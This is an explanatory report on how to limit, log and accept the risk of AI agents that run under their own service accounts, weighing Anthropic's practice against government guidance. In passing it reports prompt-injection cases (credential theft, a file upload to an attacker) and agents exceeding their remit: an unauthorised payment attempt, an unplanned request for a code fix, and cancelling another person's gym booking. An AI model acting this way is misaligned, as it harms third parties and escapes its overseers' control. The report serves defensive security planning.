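# Bounding the blast radius of a service-account AI agent in production: write access, audit logs and accepted risk

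## What a service-account agent is and what has to be decided about it

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, without a person directing each step. A tool is a function that other software runs when the model calls it, such as searching logs, posting a message or creating a document. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic arrangement as a model that calls tools in a loop. The result of each call comes back as text, which the model uses to choose its next action.

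A service account is an account that belongs to software rather than a person. Companies have long created them for backup programs and monitoring systems, which need to log in to other systems when nobody is around to type a password. Some companies now give them to AI agents. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) lists incident response, ticket triage and code review as jobs for such agents at Anthropic, the AI company where Clinton is deputy chief information security officer. Before such an agent starts work on live systems, somebody has to judge how much harm it could do and whether the company can accept that risk.

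### One outage, step by step

Suppose the checkout page of an online shop starts failing at 2:10 a.m. A monitoring program detects that errors have crossed a threshold and sends an alert, which wakes the on-call engineer and starts an agent. The agent searches the production logs, the records that live systems keep of their activity, for errors in the last half hour. It opens a channel in the company's chat system, posts what it has found and invites the payments team. The first search turned up a database timeout, so the agent runs a narrower search. Once the engineer has restored the service, the agent drafts a report on what happened and when. Anthropic's incident-response agent, the subject of the next section, works in roughly this way.

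Each of those steps has to pass a check. Before the log system runs a search, it checks a credential, a secret such as a key or short-lived token that proves which account sent the request. It then looks up the account's permission scope, meaning the actions it may take and the data it may take them on. The outage agent might be allowed to read the checkout and payment logs but not the payroll logs, to create chat channels and post in them but not delete messages, and to create documents but not edit anyone else's.

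The account's permissions don't depend on whether there is an outage, so the log system would return results for the same search on a quiet day. A credential determines what an account can do, but not what the agent should be doing. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes invoices. When the agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, it tries to pay for a renewal so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but the renewal is outside its job because signing a contract has legal consequences. OpenAI says that an employee would recognise a new commitment and ask someone, and a conventional payment program would stop because the renewal matched none of its rules, but the agent may do neither.

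### Its own account or somebody's login

The same agent could run under the engineer's login instead of a service account. Clinton places these arrangements at opposite ends of a spectrum. At one end, a service account has no human identity attached and does one job for the business. At the other, an employee sits at a keyboard working with an agent that uses her credentials, and she is responsible for the outcome, as she is for anything else done under those credentials. Clinton worries about the middle, where an agent uses a person's identity in systems that person isn't watching. If the agent posts customer data to the whole company under the engineer's name after she has gone back to bed, the record shows that she posted it.

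*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder that underlies much later work on access control, defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and so as "the unit of accountability". An engineer and an agent who share one login are one principal, so a log can't show which of them acted unless it also records something that distinguishes them. The problem is common. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, a report on guidance from the software-security non-profit OWASP, describes agents that inherit human or system credentials and leave gaps in attribution, which attackers can use to gain more permissions.

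A separate account closes that gap, but it raises the question of who is responsible for an agent that runs unattended. OpenAI's guide places responsibility with the person or organisation that deployed it. That is right but incomplete. In practice the agent needs a named owner, because responders need a specific person to contact when something goes wrong, including at night.

A separate account also doesn't reduce what the agent can reach. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, gives the example of a tool that is meant to read one user's documents but connects to the document store through a privileged account that can open every user's files. An agent using that user's own login would have had access to fewer files. The case for a service account therefore depends on someone having restricted its permissions.

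### Least privilege and least agency

The rule for cutting down an agent's permissions is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as having every program and every user operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also minimizes interactions among privileged programs, so unintended uses of a privilege are less likely, and it leaves fewer programs to examine if a privilege is misused. Under a companion principle, fail-safe defaults, the system refuses everything that nobody has expressly allowed. Payroll logs therefore stay closed to the outage agent without anyone having to think of payroll, even if the agent misreads the alert or an attacker takes control of it.

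Least privilege in this form limits what an account may reach, but not how often the agent uses a permission or how it combines permissions. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a leader of OWASP's work on agents, gives an example. A tool accepts plain-language commands, such as a request to clean up old items and send a summary. An attacker supplies text that leads the agent to treat valid records as old. The agent deletes them, then emails the summary and the affected data outside the company, with each call within its permissions.

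OWASP traces such failures to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. A permission review deals directly with excessive permissions but only partly with the other two. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a further list that OWASP published in December 2025, and OWASP's guidance for agents added a wider rule called least agency. According to TechRepublic, the rule is that an agent should get only the minimum autonomy its task requires. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, lists least agency among OWASP's remedies for tool misuse, along with least privilege for tools, approval of individual actions, and controls on where data can leave. Anthropic has also adopted the term. According to the news site ForkLog, Anthropic's guidance covers an agent's actions, how often it makes calls and the areas open to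 it, as well as its access rights.

Least agency extends least privilege from the account to the agent's behaviour by limiting what each tool may do, how often and where. The outage agent might be allowed to post only in channels it has opened, send at most thirty messages an hour, and create documents only in one folder. An ordinary permission list, such as "may post messages, may create documents", would include none of these limits.

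### Why a script is easier to scope

A script that handled the checkout failure would also need an account, but scoping that account is routine. A reviewer reads the script, finds that it runs four commands, and grants the permissions for those four. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps. A developer builds an app for a fixed set of purposes, and an analyst can inspect its code to see whether it needs the permissions it requests. An agent has no such code to inspect, because the model in effect writes a new program for each task as it goes.

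The paper's example is a browser agent told to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where developers track their work, saying that the job is done. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs write access. The paper considers it secure to clear the agent's working context and derive new permissions for each request, but the agent would then lose what it had learned.

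A service-account agent is easier than this, because it has one job, which does not change from sentence to sentence. But the tasks within that job vary. One night the cause is a database timeout, another night an expired certificate, so the account must already have the permissions for every outage its designers thought likely. On any given night it therefore has more access than the task requires, even if its permissions are tightly scoped to the job. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", which suggests that NIST had no settled answer in February 2026.

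An agent's instructions can also change while it works. An agent that reads issue 745 and finds that it depends on another issue may read that one too, which the user will probably welcome. Prompt injection uses the same mechanism. Someone places text in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. In the outage, an attacker might type a command into the shop's address field, and the failed order might carry it into the logs, where the agent might read it. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish the harmful case from the useful one by where the new instruction came from and how far it shifts the task. They add that current agents lack good ways to tell where an instruction came from.

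### How much could go wrong

The outage agent's tools let it create a channel, invite people, post messages and create a document. This list of create, change, delete and send actions is its declared write surface. Its effective write surface is everything it can cause to change by any route, including changes that don't appear in its own permissions. If it posts that the database needs a restart, a tired engineer may restart it. A second agent that reads the channel may have permission to edit code. A log line may contain a password that opens another system.

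Blast radius is the most damage the agent could do if it erred or if an attacker hijacked it. Clinton estimates it as scope (from one file to the whole organisation) times severity (an anomaly, an annoyance, a data exposure or a true incident). Neither factor has a unit, so the product is a way to rank agents, not a measurement. With the same permission to post, an agent could put a mildly sensitive log line in a locked incident channel, which rates low on both factors, or customer addresses in a channel that every employee can read, which rates higher on both.

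OpenAI's guide breaks the estimate into parts. The reachable surface includes the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send to. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with the controls in force. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential thing the agent can bring about before someone or something else must make an independent decision. In the guide's example, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies for a person to approve. The approval step can stop a bad reply from going out, but by then the agent may have read a sensitive record, which could still leak by another permitted path. Counting only writes would therefore understate the blast radius.

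### Noticing and stopping

Most large companies copy logs from many systems into a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which searches them by rule and raises alerts. Audit coverage is the share of an agent's actions that the company records and can attribute to that agent. If the outage agent makes forty tool calls and the document system doesn't record two of them, coverage is 95 per cent. It falls further if the chat system logs the agent's messages under a bot account that several programs share.

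Suppose that at 2:31 the agent posts a log extract containing customer addresses to the company-wide channel. A SIEM rule that looks for addresses in chat fires at 2:37, so the detection latency, the time from the action until a person or an automatic rule flags it as wrong, is six minutes. By 2:48 the engineer has disabled the account and cancelled its live tokens. The containment time, from detection until the agent can do no more, is therefore eleven minutes. The agent had seventeen minutes in all, which is a long time for software. Without that rule, a colleague might spot the message shortly after nine, and the detection latency would be about six and a half hours even though the SIEM held the same entry.

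Containment can also take longer than it appears to. OpenAI's guide advises companies to verify that access already issued no longer works and that work already delegated has stopped. If the outage agent had asked another agent for help at 2:40, disabling its own account at 2:48 would not have cancelled that request.

Relying on records instead of prevention is an old idea. Saltzer and Schroeder call it compromise recording and compare it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get in but the owner will find the damage. They reported that computer systems rarely used it, because a clever attacker can undo both the damage and the record of it.

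### The decision

Whatever the company does about permissions and alerts, some risk will remain. In the outage, this residual risk might be the chance that the agent posts a sensitive log line to the right channel, but someone there should not have seen it. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to operate with a stated residual risk, made by a person with the authority to make it. An engineer who switches the agent on because the old process was tedious has not accepted the risk in this sense, even if it turns out to be small. Clinton likewise describes accepting risk as an act for humans who are entitled to perform it.

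That person has to decide whether this agent may run with these permissions. One option is to limit what the agent can write, log all its writes, and accept the remaining risk. A more cautious option is to use agents only for low-risk work, where even a bad estimate of the blast radius would do little harm. A third is to have a check outside the model authorise each action when the agent requests it, instead of making one decision for the whole account.

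## The case for bounding the writes, logging everything and accepting the rest

Clinton argues that when a security team refuses to approve agents, employees connect them anyway, and the company then has agents that send it no logs and that it usually can't switch off. He doesn't favour approval without controls either, because the first serious incident will set back the company's whole AI programme. Since neither course removes the risk, he wants security teams to make it "legible and bounded", so that the company can see what an agent is doing, know roughly how much harm it could cause, and decide whether to accept that.

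Some evidence suggests that unsanctioned use is costly. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) cites 2025 IBM research in which organisations with a lot of ungoverned AI use paid $670,000 more per breach on average. But a company that has lost track of its AI tools may be careless in other ways that also make breaches expensive, and the figure doesn't show whether refusals caused the ungoverned use. Clinton relies on experience for that link. Compliance staff at Anthropic who aren't engineers built their own agents on an internal platform, and he concludes that people go around security when the approved route is slow.

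The argument fits personal assistants better than service accounts. An employee can connect an assistant to her email in a few minutes without asking anyone, but an administrator usually has to grant an account that reads production logs. Refusing an incident-response agent its own account therefore wouldn't necessarily produce a hidden copy with the same access. But it might lead an engineer to leave an agent running overnight under her own login, the arrangement Clinton most wants to avoid.

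He expects companies to accept different amounts of risk. In Anthropic's *Secure the Advantage*, a webinar from May 2026, he said that a start-up without customer data might let agents run nearly everything, while a health-care company might have to be very careful. He placed Anthropic mostly on the safe side. For each deployment, he said, his team works out the worst thing that could happen and reduces it with a technical or human control.

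### Why Anthropic limits the damage first

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, also from May 2026, explains the reasoning behind this. By then, Anthropic routinely gave Claude, its AI model, enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Anthropic divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. Training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents become more capable and companies give them more access. Companies also increasingly lose more by not using agents, so Anthropic expects them to deploy agents anyway and treats capping the damage as the engineering problem.

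If failures fall from one task in 1,000 to one in 10,000 while the loss from each failure rises from $5,000 to $100,000, the expected loss per task doubles from $5 to $10. A falling failure rate therefore doesn't guarantee a lower expected loss. Anthropic publishes neither figure for its own agents, so outsiders can't tell whether the failure rate or the loss per failure is changing faster.

The failure rates that Anthropic does publish also depend on how many attempts an attacker makes. In a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6 per cent when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. The model did much worse when the instruction came from its own user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting in a prompt that looked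 like routine setup work. One step asked Claude to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits outside the model would have prevented this, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach.

The other protection is to have a person approve each step, but users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved about 93 per cent of requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the number of requests grew. It therefore prefers containment, which means limiting in advance what the agent can reach. In a submission to NIST in March, Anthropic (2026) argued that companies focus too much on whether an attacker could compromise the model and too little on how much damage would follow. A model that obeys an injected instruction can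 do far more damage with broad access to files and a store of credentials than in a closed environment with few tools.

### The incident-response agent and its four answers

In April 2025, according to Expansión's *Anthropic advierte que los empleados 100% impulsados por IA están a un año de distancia* (2025), Clinton said there was not yet a complete way to decide what permissions an AI employee should have or to audit what it did. At about that time, Anthropic built a much narrower agent to help with its incidents. Its three tools let it read production logs, which Clinton says contain no personal information; open an incident channel in Slack and run the incident process there; and draft the postmortem in a Google Doc.

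Clinton's team asks four questions about every proposed agent, starting with what untrusted content it reads. He counts as untrusted anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter, including outside email, web pages and public code. The answer determines how much a person has to check. For example, an agent that handles email and also reads web search results should by default draft external emails for a person to send. If an agent reads nothing untrusted, Clinton puts the risk specific to agents near zero and advises moving quickly.

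He said the incident agent read no untrusted content. Its inputs were Anthropic's own logs and internal Slack messages, so an attacker would need to be an insider or to have taken over an insider's account. That is true only if outsiders can't get text into the logs, which isn't obvious for a system that records what its users send. "Near zero" is also too strong, judging by Anthropic's submission to NIST, which describes agents that do harm without being attacked or exceeding their permissions. In one example, which involves no untrusted content, a user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and those from a particular person. She means only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either.

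Next, Clinton asks what the agent can do and on whose behalf. An agent that only reads needs fewer controls than one that also writes, and the ability to run code or send data over the network adds further risk. The incident agent had its own service account. It could read throughout its tools, but it could write only new documents and Slack messages. Anthropic didn't let it edit or delete anything, so it couldn't damage an existing record. Anthropic also barred it from changing permissions, so it couldn't give itself more access, and from connecting to outside systems, so it couldn't send a log extract straight to an attacker.

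The agent's effective write access proved wider than this declared list. In November 2025, after Anthropic upgraded the underlying model and changed nothing else, the agent used Slack to ask a second agent for a code fix.

The worst outcome Anthropic could construct when estimating the blast radius was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in an incident channel that was already locked down. Because that outcome was so mild, Anthropic could approve the agent without having a person check each message. A more serious one would have called for narrower posting rights or a review step.

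The estimate leaves out any outcome that nobody thought of. For example, Clinton doesn't say whether the account could also post outside the incident channel, where more people would see a log extract.

Bad advice may matter more, because advice is most of what the agent produces. In his talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Anthropic reliability engineer Palcuie praises Claude's speed at searching logs but describes a mistake it kept making. When Anthropic's servers lose a cache of saved work, they have to redo that work, so requests and errors rise together. Claude would blame the extra requests instead of the lost cache and recommend more servers. Palcuie had corrected it six or seven times, and he thought a new colleague would believe the diagnosis. He was using Claude directly, not the agent that Clinton's team approved, and he gives no error rate. Still, an agent can give a confident wrong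 diagnosis without exceeding its permissions, and that could prolong an outage and do more harm than a leaked log line.

Clinton's remaining question, on observability, is whether the company can tell the agent's actions from a user's and whether the records reach its SIEM. Without those records, nobody can check the other three answers once the agent is running. He reports that every action of the incident agent went to Anthropic's SIEM, so anything unexpected would surface in "minutes, not weeks".

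Complete logging doesn't guarantee that speed. In *Secure the Advantage*, Clinton says security leaders will need to respond within minutes, which is a target rather than a measurement. He compares this with the 67 days that organisations took on average to contain an insider incident, according to the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. Anthropic has been slower than minutes elsewhere. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* reports that Claude models reached real systems in three incidents during security tests, and that Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed more than 141,000 past test runs. Those tests ran in a misconfigured outside environment, so they aren't direct evidence about the incident agent's alerts.

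Anthropic approved the agent based on these four answers. Clinton concludes that the agent carried some risk, but that it had "a bounded write surface with full audit coverage" and his team was comfortable with that. He doesn't name the person who accepted the risk.

### Removing an action instead of forbidding it

If a company tells an agent "never delete anything" in its prompt but leaves it the delete tool, the safety of the production database depends on the model not using that tool. Specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, warn that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden", Help Net Security reports. They recommend refusing every tool call that no rule allows.

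Clinton would remove the delete action from the agent's tool list, so the surrounding software would have no delete function to run, regardless of the model's input or output. Administrators of Anthropic's business products can disable individual actions within a connection, so an agent might draft emails but not send them, or search files but not delete them.

*Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a critical review of an Anthropic white paper on agent security, picks out the paper's useful test of whether a control makes an attack impossible or just tedious. A prompt makes deletion tedious at best, while removing the deletion tool makes it impossible by that route. But Clinton warns that an agent with access to an engineer's browser or command line could delete the same database another way, so the account's permissions should exclude deletion too. The agent could still delete the database using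 the engineer's credentials, so the method works best for an agent like the incident responder, which has a few fixed tools and no general-purpose ones.

It can be useful to limit how an agent uses an action, as well as which actions it can take. Anthropic told NIST that an agent that needs to read email may not need to read all of it, and that one that makes payments may not need to pay just anyone. It added that the protocols that connect agents to tools support such limits unevenly. Removing an action altogether also has a drawback. An agent that can't delete can't take down its own mistaken message, so somebody else has to do it.

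### Keeping credentials away from the agent

Clinton's rule is that the environment an agent runs in should never hold "a credential worth stealing". Anthropic's *How agent identity works* describes how this works in Claude Tag, a product in which Claude joins shared Slack channels under its own service accounts. Claude works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains no keys. When it needs data from another system, its request passes through a proxy, a program that controls all traffic leaving the sandbox and checks the destination against the administrator's rules. If a rule matches a connection, the proxy fetches the credential from a separate store, attaches it and forwards the request. The proxy blocks any destination that no rule allows.

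The agent holds no password, so an attacker cannot persuade it to reveal one. Anthropic has continued this practice in newer products. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) describes a personal agent for which a separate service adds the sign-in tokens.

The agent can still use the access the credential provides. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, points out in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that a proxy that attaches credentials to any request will also do so for a hijacked agent. He wants each agent behind the proxy to have its own identity, narrow permissions and a list of allowed destinations.

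An agent can leak data even through an allowed destination. Anthropic describes a flaw, reported by an outside party, in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's service was on its list of allowed destinations. Anthropic then changed the proxy to accept only requests that carried the session's token. The incident agent had no external connections, which would have ruled out this route, but Clinton doesn't say whether the agent also worked behind a credential proxy.

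### Starting with a small group

By default, Anthropic enables an agent for a few people, watches its records and then widens access. It first released Claude in Chrome, an agent that browses the web, to about a thousand subscribers. According to Anthropic's submission to NIST, what it learned from them shaped the safeguards it added before opening the product to all paying users.

Anthropic's advice on how much access to give at the start is less consistent. *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) recommends starting with basic permissions in a few channels and making each extension a deliberate decision after someone has read the audit trail. It also reports that the teams that get the most from the product grant "generous access from the start" and cut it back later. This reverses least agency by giving the agent its widest permissions when the team knows least about it.

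A small trial is much more likely to reveal common faults than rare ones. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one in 1,000 incidents, a trial of 100 incidents has only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. The trial also tests only one version of the model, and a new version may use the same permissions differently, as happened with the incident agent in November 2025. A trial can therefore justify widening access gradually, but it can't replace a low limit on the damage.

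### The evidence behind the case

Everything public about the incident agent comes from Anthropic, which sells agents and benefits if security teams approve them. Assodigitale's *Anthropic*, an Italian article on Clinton's guide, makes this objection and recommends checking the company's claims against independent standards from OWASP and NIST. It also notes that Claude Cowork's activity didn't reach Anthropic's formal audit logs, although the guide treats observability as essential. Clinton himself discloses that gap and the incident agent's unplanned request for a code fix, which is evidence of his candour but doesn't give outsiders a way to check the rest of the account.

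He also doesn't publish the figures needed to test his verdict: how many incidents the agent handled, how often its diagnosis was wrong, how many alerts its actions raised, and how long staff took to notice the ones that mattered. Anthropic's *Claude on call*, about a later agent with its own service account and more tools, comes closer to providing them. That agent handles failures in the systems that test and release Anthropic's code. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and in the fastest cases it names the cause within four minutes. The article acknowledges that Claude doesn't always get it right the first time but gives no error rate.

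## The case for keeping agents to low-risk work

Clinton's approval depends on an estimate of the worst an agent could do. Six government cyber security agencies doubt that anyone can yet make such estimates reliably, so they would also limit the work that organisations give to agents. They set out this position in May 2026 in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA and the NSA in the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

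The agencies recommend never giving an agent "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems", and say that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping a low-value process, which may be safer than handing it to an agent.

The word "only" fits awkwardly with some of their later advice. The agencies tell organisations to begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks, which implies that other tasks may follow. They recommend deploying agents in phases, with growing access and autonomy, and evaluating them continuously to decide when to expand or reduce their scope. They also describe how several agents and a person should jointly approve high-stakes actions, which an agent confined to low-risk work would rarely take. But in its own summary, the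 Australian Signals Directorate (2026) tells organisations both to deploy incrementally and to limit agents to low-risk tasks. The agencies most likely mean that low-risk work is the limit for now, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. They don't say how an organisation would know that this had happened.

### Recommendations and invented examples

The agencies sort the dangers into five groups:

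- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when an attacker steals its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets the agent up, for example if it checks permissions only when the agent starts.
- Behaviour risks include an agent reaching its goal in a way nobody intended, as well as an attacker manipulating it.
- Structural risks come from connections between agents and tools, which let one failure spread.
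- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which component caused an action.

Each group comes with a scenario. In the one on privilege, an organisation lets an agent manage procurement approvals and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation reviews those permissions only once, at the start, and other agents gradually come to trust whatever the procurement agent produces. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The attack is detected late because the activity in the logs looks like a trusted agent doing its job.

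In another scenario, an agent that installs software patches has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider isn't a member of the privileged IT group. The agencies classify this under behaviour, but the agent could delete the logs only because its account allowed it.

Both scenarios are invented, so they show how an agent could do harm but not how often agents do. The organisation could have prevented the deletion by removing the patching agent's access to the firewall logs, and could still have used the agent for patches. Narrower permissions help less with the procurement agent, because its job is to approve payments. An attacker who controls the agent can misuse that permission even if the organisation has removed all the others, so this scenario is the better argument for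 choosing a different task.

The agencies firmly advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. They want organisations to prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without a person's prior approval, and give system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records as examples. An agent's request to delete logs should stay in quarantine until a person reviews it.

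They ask organisations to log an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, to keep a unified log of exchanges between agents, and to deny agents write access to the logs. They concede that this is hard because agents produce very large records, and much of the content is repetitive or irrelevant to oversight.

Their advice on reversibility is less specific. They want organisations to be able to reverse what an agent has done after a task, to restore an earlier version of an agent that starts behaving unpredictably, and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. They don't say how quickly an organisation should be able to undo an action, or how it should handle irreversible actions.

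### Why limit the task

The agencies give two reasons to expect an estimate of blast radius to miss something. Agents can combine tools in sequences their designers didn't foresee, and tests may not reveal this beforehand. The agencies say current evaluation methods may give different results after small changes in wording, and capture only some of the conditions of real use. An agent may also behave differently when tested. The agencies conclude that these gaps can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

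If so, it is safest to limit the agent's task, because a person can judge how much a job matters without predicting what the agent will do. Suppose a security team has a one-in-ten chance of overlooking any agent's worst outcome. If the agent drafts minutes of routine meetings, that outcome might cost $5,000. If it approves supplier payments, it might cost $5 million. The expected loss is $500 for the first agent and $500,000 for the second, so the team can see which is safer without knowing what it has overlooked. The incident agent's unplanned request for a code fix suggests that even a careful team can overlook what an agent might do.

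A case from August 2026 casts doubt on the argument's assumption that an agent with a harmless job can do only harmless things. NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System* describes how an Australian named Andrew was testing OpenClaw, a popular agent program, with Anthropic's Claude. He asked it to book a gym class, and it found a flaw in the booking software that let it book months further ahead than the gym allowed. He was fourth on the waiting list for another class, so he asked whether it could move him to the top. The agent replied that the software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and that it had tested this by successfully cancelling the reservation of the person in first place. Andrew asked it to undo the change, but it couldn't put the person back.

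The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked the case to the guidance in a notice published on 11 August. It said the agent had taken an action that the user hadn't explicitly approved and that the agent couldn't reverse. It called this specification gaming, which means achieving the literal objective in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. It advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a person approve their actions, particularly where other people or outside services are involved.

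But booking a gym class is already a low-risk task. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) points out that companies nearly always use bookings to advertise agents. The case therefore supports the agencies' claim that agents are unpredictable better than it supports their advice to keep agents to low-risk work. A flaw in someone else's software determined what the agent could change, and Andrew couldn't have considered that flaw when he chose the task. Still, the person the agent removed lost only a place in a queue for a gym class, and the same behaviour on a hospital's waiting list would have been far worse.

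The evidence for the case is thin. The directorate relied on a report by ABC News, and the company behind the booking software wouldn't discuss specific security matters. Andrew's agent was a personal assistant with open internet access, and a service-account agent that can't connect to outside systems couldn't have reached the gym. The agencies recommend mechanisms that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving into higher-risk activities by itself. Without them, assigning an agent low-risk tasks doesn't prevent it from doing riskier ones.

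### Is reading production logs a low-risk task?

Anthropic's incident-response agent is a useful test case because it works on important systems but can change very little. It would not qualify as low-risk if a company judged risk by the systems an agent touches, because it reads production logs during outages, when the systems behind them need the most care. Clinton describes its permissions as "reads everywhere", which is hard to reconcile with a rule against broad access.

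If the company judges risk by the writes it allows, the same agent qualifies as low-risk because it can't edit or delete anything. Clinton counts it among Anthropic's "low-risk agents". An agent that manages the calendar for office parties would get the opposite results. The calendar isn't a critical system, but an agent that can delete every entry and email outside guests could do more direct damage than one that only reads logs.

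The agencies don't define "low-risk", so two security teams could apply the same sentence to the incident agent and reach opposite decisions. They come closest when they advise classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. That favours assessing actions over systems, but disclosure counts as well as writes. Deleting a Slack message that contains a log extract reverses the write, but not the disclosure to colleagues who have already read it.

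Whether an agent fits the agencies' guidance also depends on what the logs contain. An online shop whose logs include customers' names and addresses could give an agent the same permissions as Anthropic did and would have to call its work sensitive. Even Anthropic's agent could post "mildly sensitive" log lines, so it arguably meets the agencies' low-risk condition but not a literal reading of their non-sensitive one. A company that follows the guidance strictly would have to remove such lines from the logs first or not use the agent.

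### Do refusals push agents out of sight?

Clinton's warning that refusals lead to hidden agents applies only partly here, because the agencies don't propose a ban, and a company that follows their advice can still offer staff approved agents for low-risk work. But the company would still refuse some requests, and the employees it turns down might run hidden agents.

One of the six agencies, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), largely accepts Clinton's premise. In September 2026 it published advice on shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without approval. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* quotes the NCSC's warning that employees will probably keep adopting new services where security policies "cannot meet business needs". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, the centre wants organisations to reduce shadow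 AI rather than try to eliminate it, since they can't block every tool, and it refers them to the six-agency guidance. In older guidance on unapproved technology in general, the NCSC warns that if an organisation punishes staff, their peers will be reluctant to reveal their own unapproved practices.

This is an official judgement, and the figure the centre cites for how common shadow AI is comes from Microsoft, which sells AI tools of the kind employers approve. *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71 per cent of UK employees have used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. The survey gives only limited support to the idea that refusals are to blame. Among respondents, 28 per cent said their company offered no approved option, while 41 per cent said they were used to the tool from their personal life.

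Research from outside the industry is scarcer. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44 per cent of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61 per cent had avoided revealing their use. The survey shows that people conceal AI use, but not that they conceal more of it under stricter policies. *Detecting Shadow AI* also cites a mathematical model in which prohibition leaves about as much risk as baseline measures do, but that result depends on the model's assumptions.

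The most direct evidence comes from *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals. Some participants whose employers prohibited generative AI said they used it secretly, and three used it on personal laptops to avoid leaving traces on company devices. The sample is small, and the participants had an unusually strong reason to break the rules, because the tools helped them keep up at work. They were also using generative AI tools in general, not giving an agent standing access to production systems.

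Most figures specific to agents come from companies that sell ways to find them. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports data from one such company, Nudge Security. Among its customers with at least one agent, the median organisation had seven, and the agents often ran on the credentials of the employee who built them. The figures don't show how many of those employees had first asked for permission and been refused.

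A company that refuses some agents can also detect some of the ones that employees run anyway. Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows computers and tested it on 12 synthetic agents, running each test five times. It found every agent in most runs and raised no false alarms on ordinary programs designed to behave like agents. But it caught an agent that ran intermittently in only about one scan in three, and it can't detect agents that run in the cloud. The tests used a single workstation, so they don't show how well the detector would work across a company.

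Approval doesn't guarantee safety either. LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI* describes a survey for the security company BlackFog in which 77 per cent of the organisations that had exposed sensitive data through AI said an approved tool was involved. Staff may use approved tools more, so the figure doesn't show that those tools are more dangerous. On this evidence, a blanket ban on AI tools would probably lead some staff to use them secretly, but none of it covers what happens when a company refuses an agent a production service account.

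### Where the agencies and Clinton agree

In practice, the agencies and Clinton would impose many of the same controls. Both would give an agent its own identity and only the permissions its task needs, and keep records that let staff follow what it does. They would widen access gradually and have a person review destructive or irreversible actions. Clinton concluded from the incident agent's unplanned request that companies should limit access and actions rather than design around what they believe a model can do. The agencies similarly tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly.

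Clinton and the agencies disagree about what should follow from a good record. Clinton sees low-risk agents as practice for approving more autonomous ones, and he advises security teams to plan for the models that will exist in six months. The agencies would wait for better evaluation methods. They also worry more than Clinton does about agents that nobody has attacked. Clinton would move quickly if an agent reads only trusted input, but the agencies give the example of an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts.

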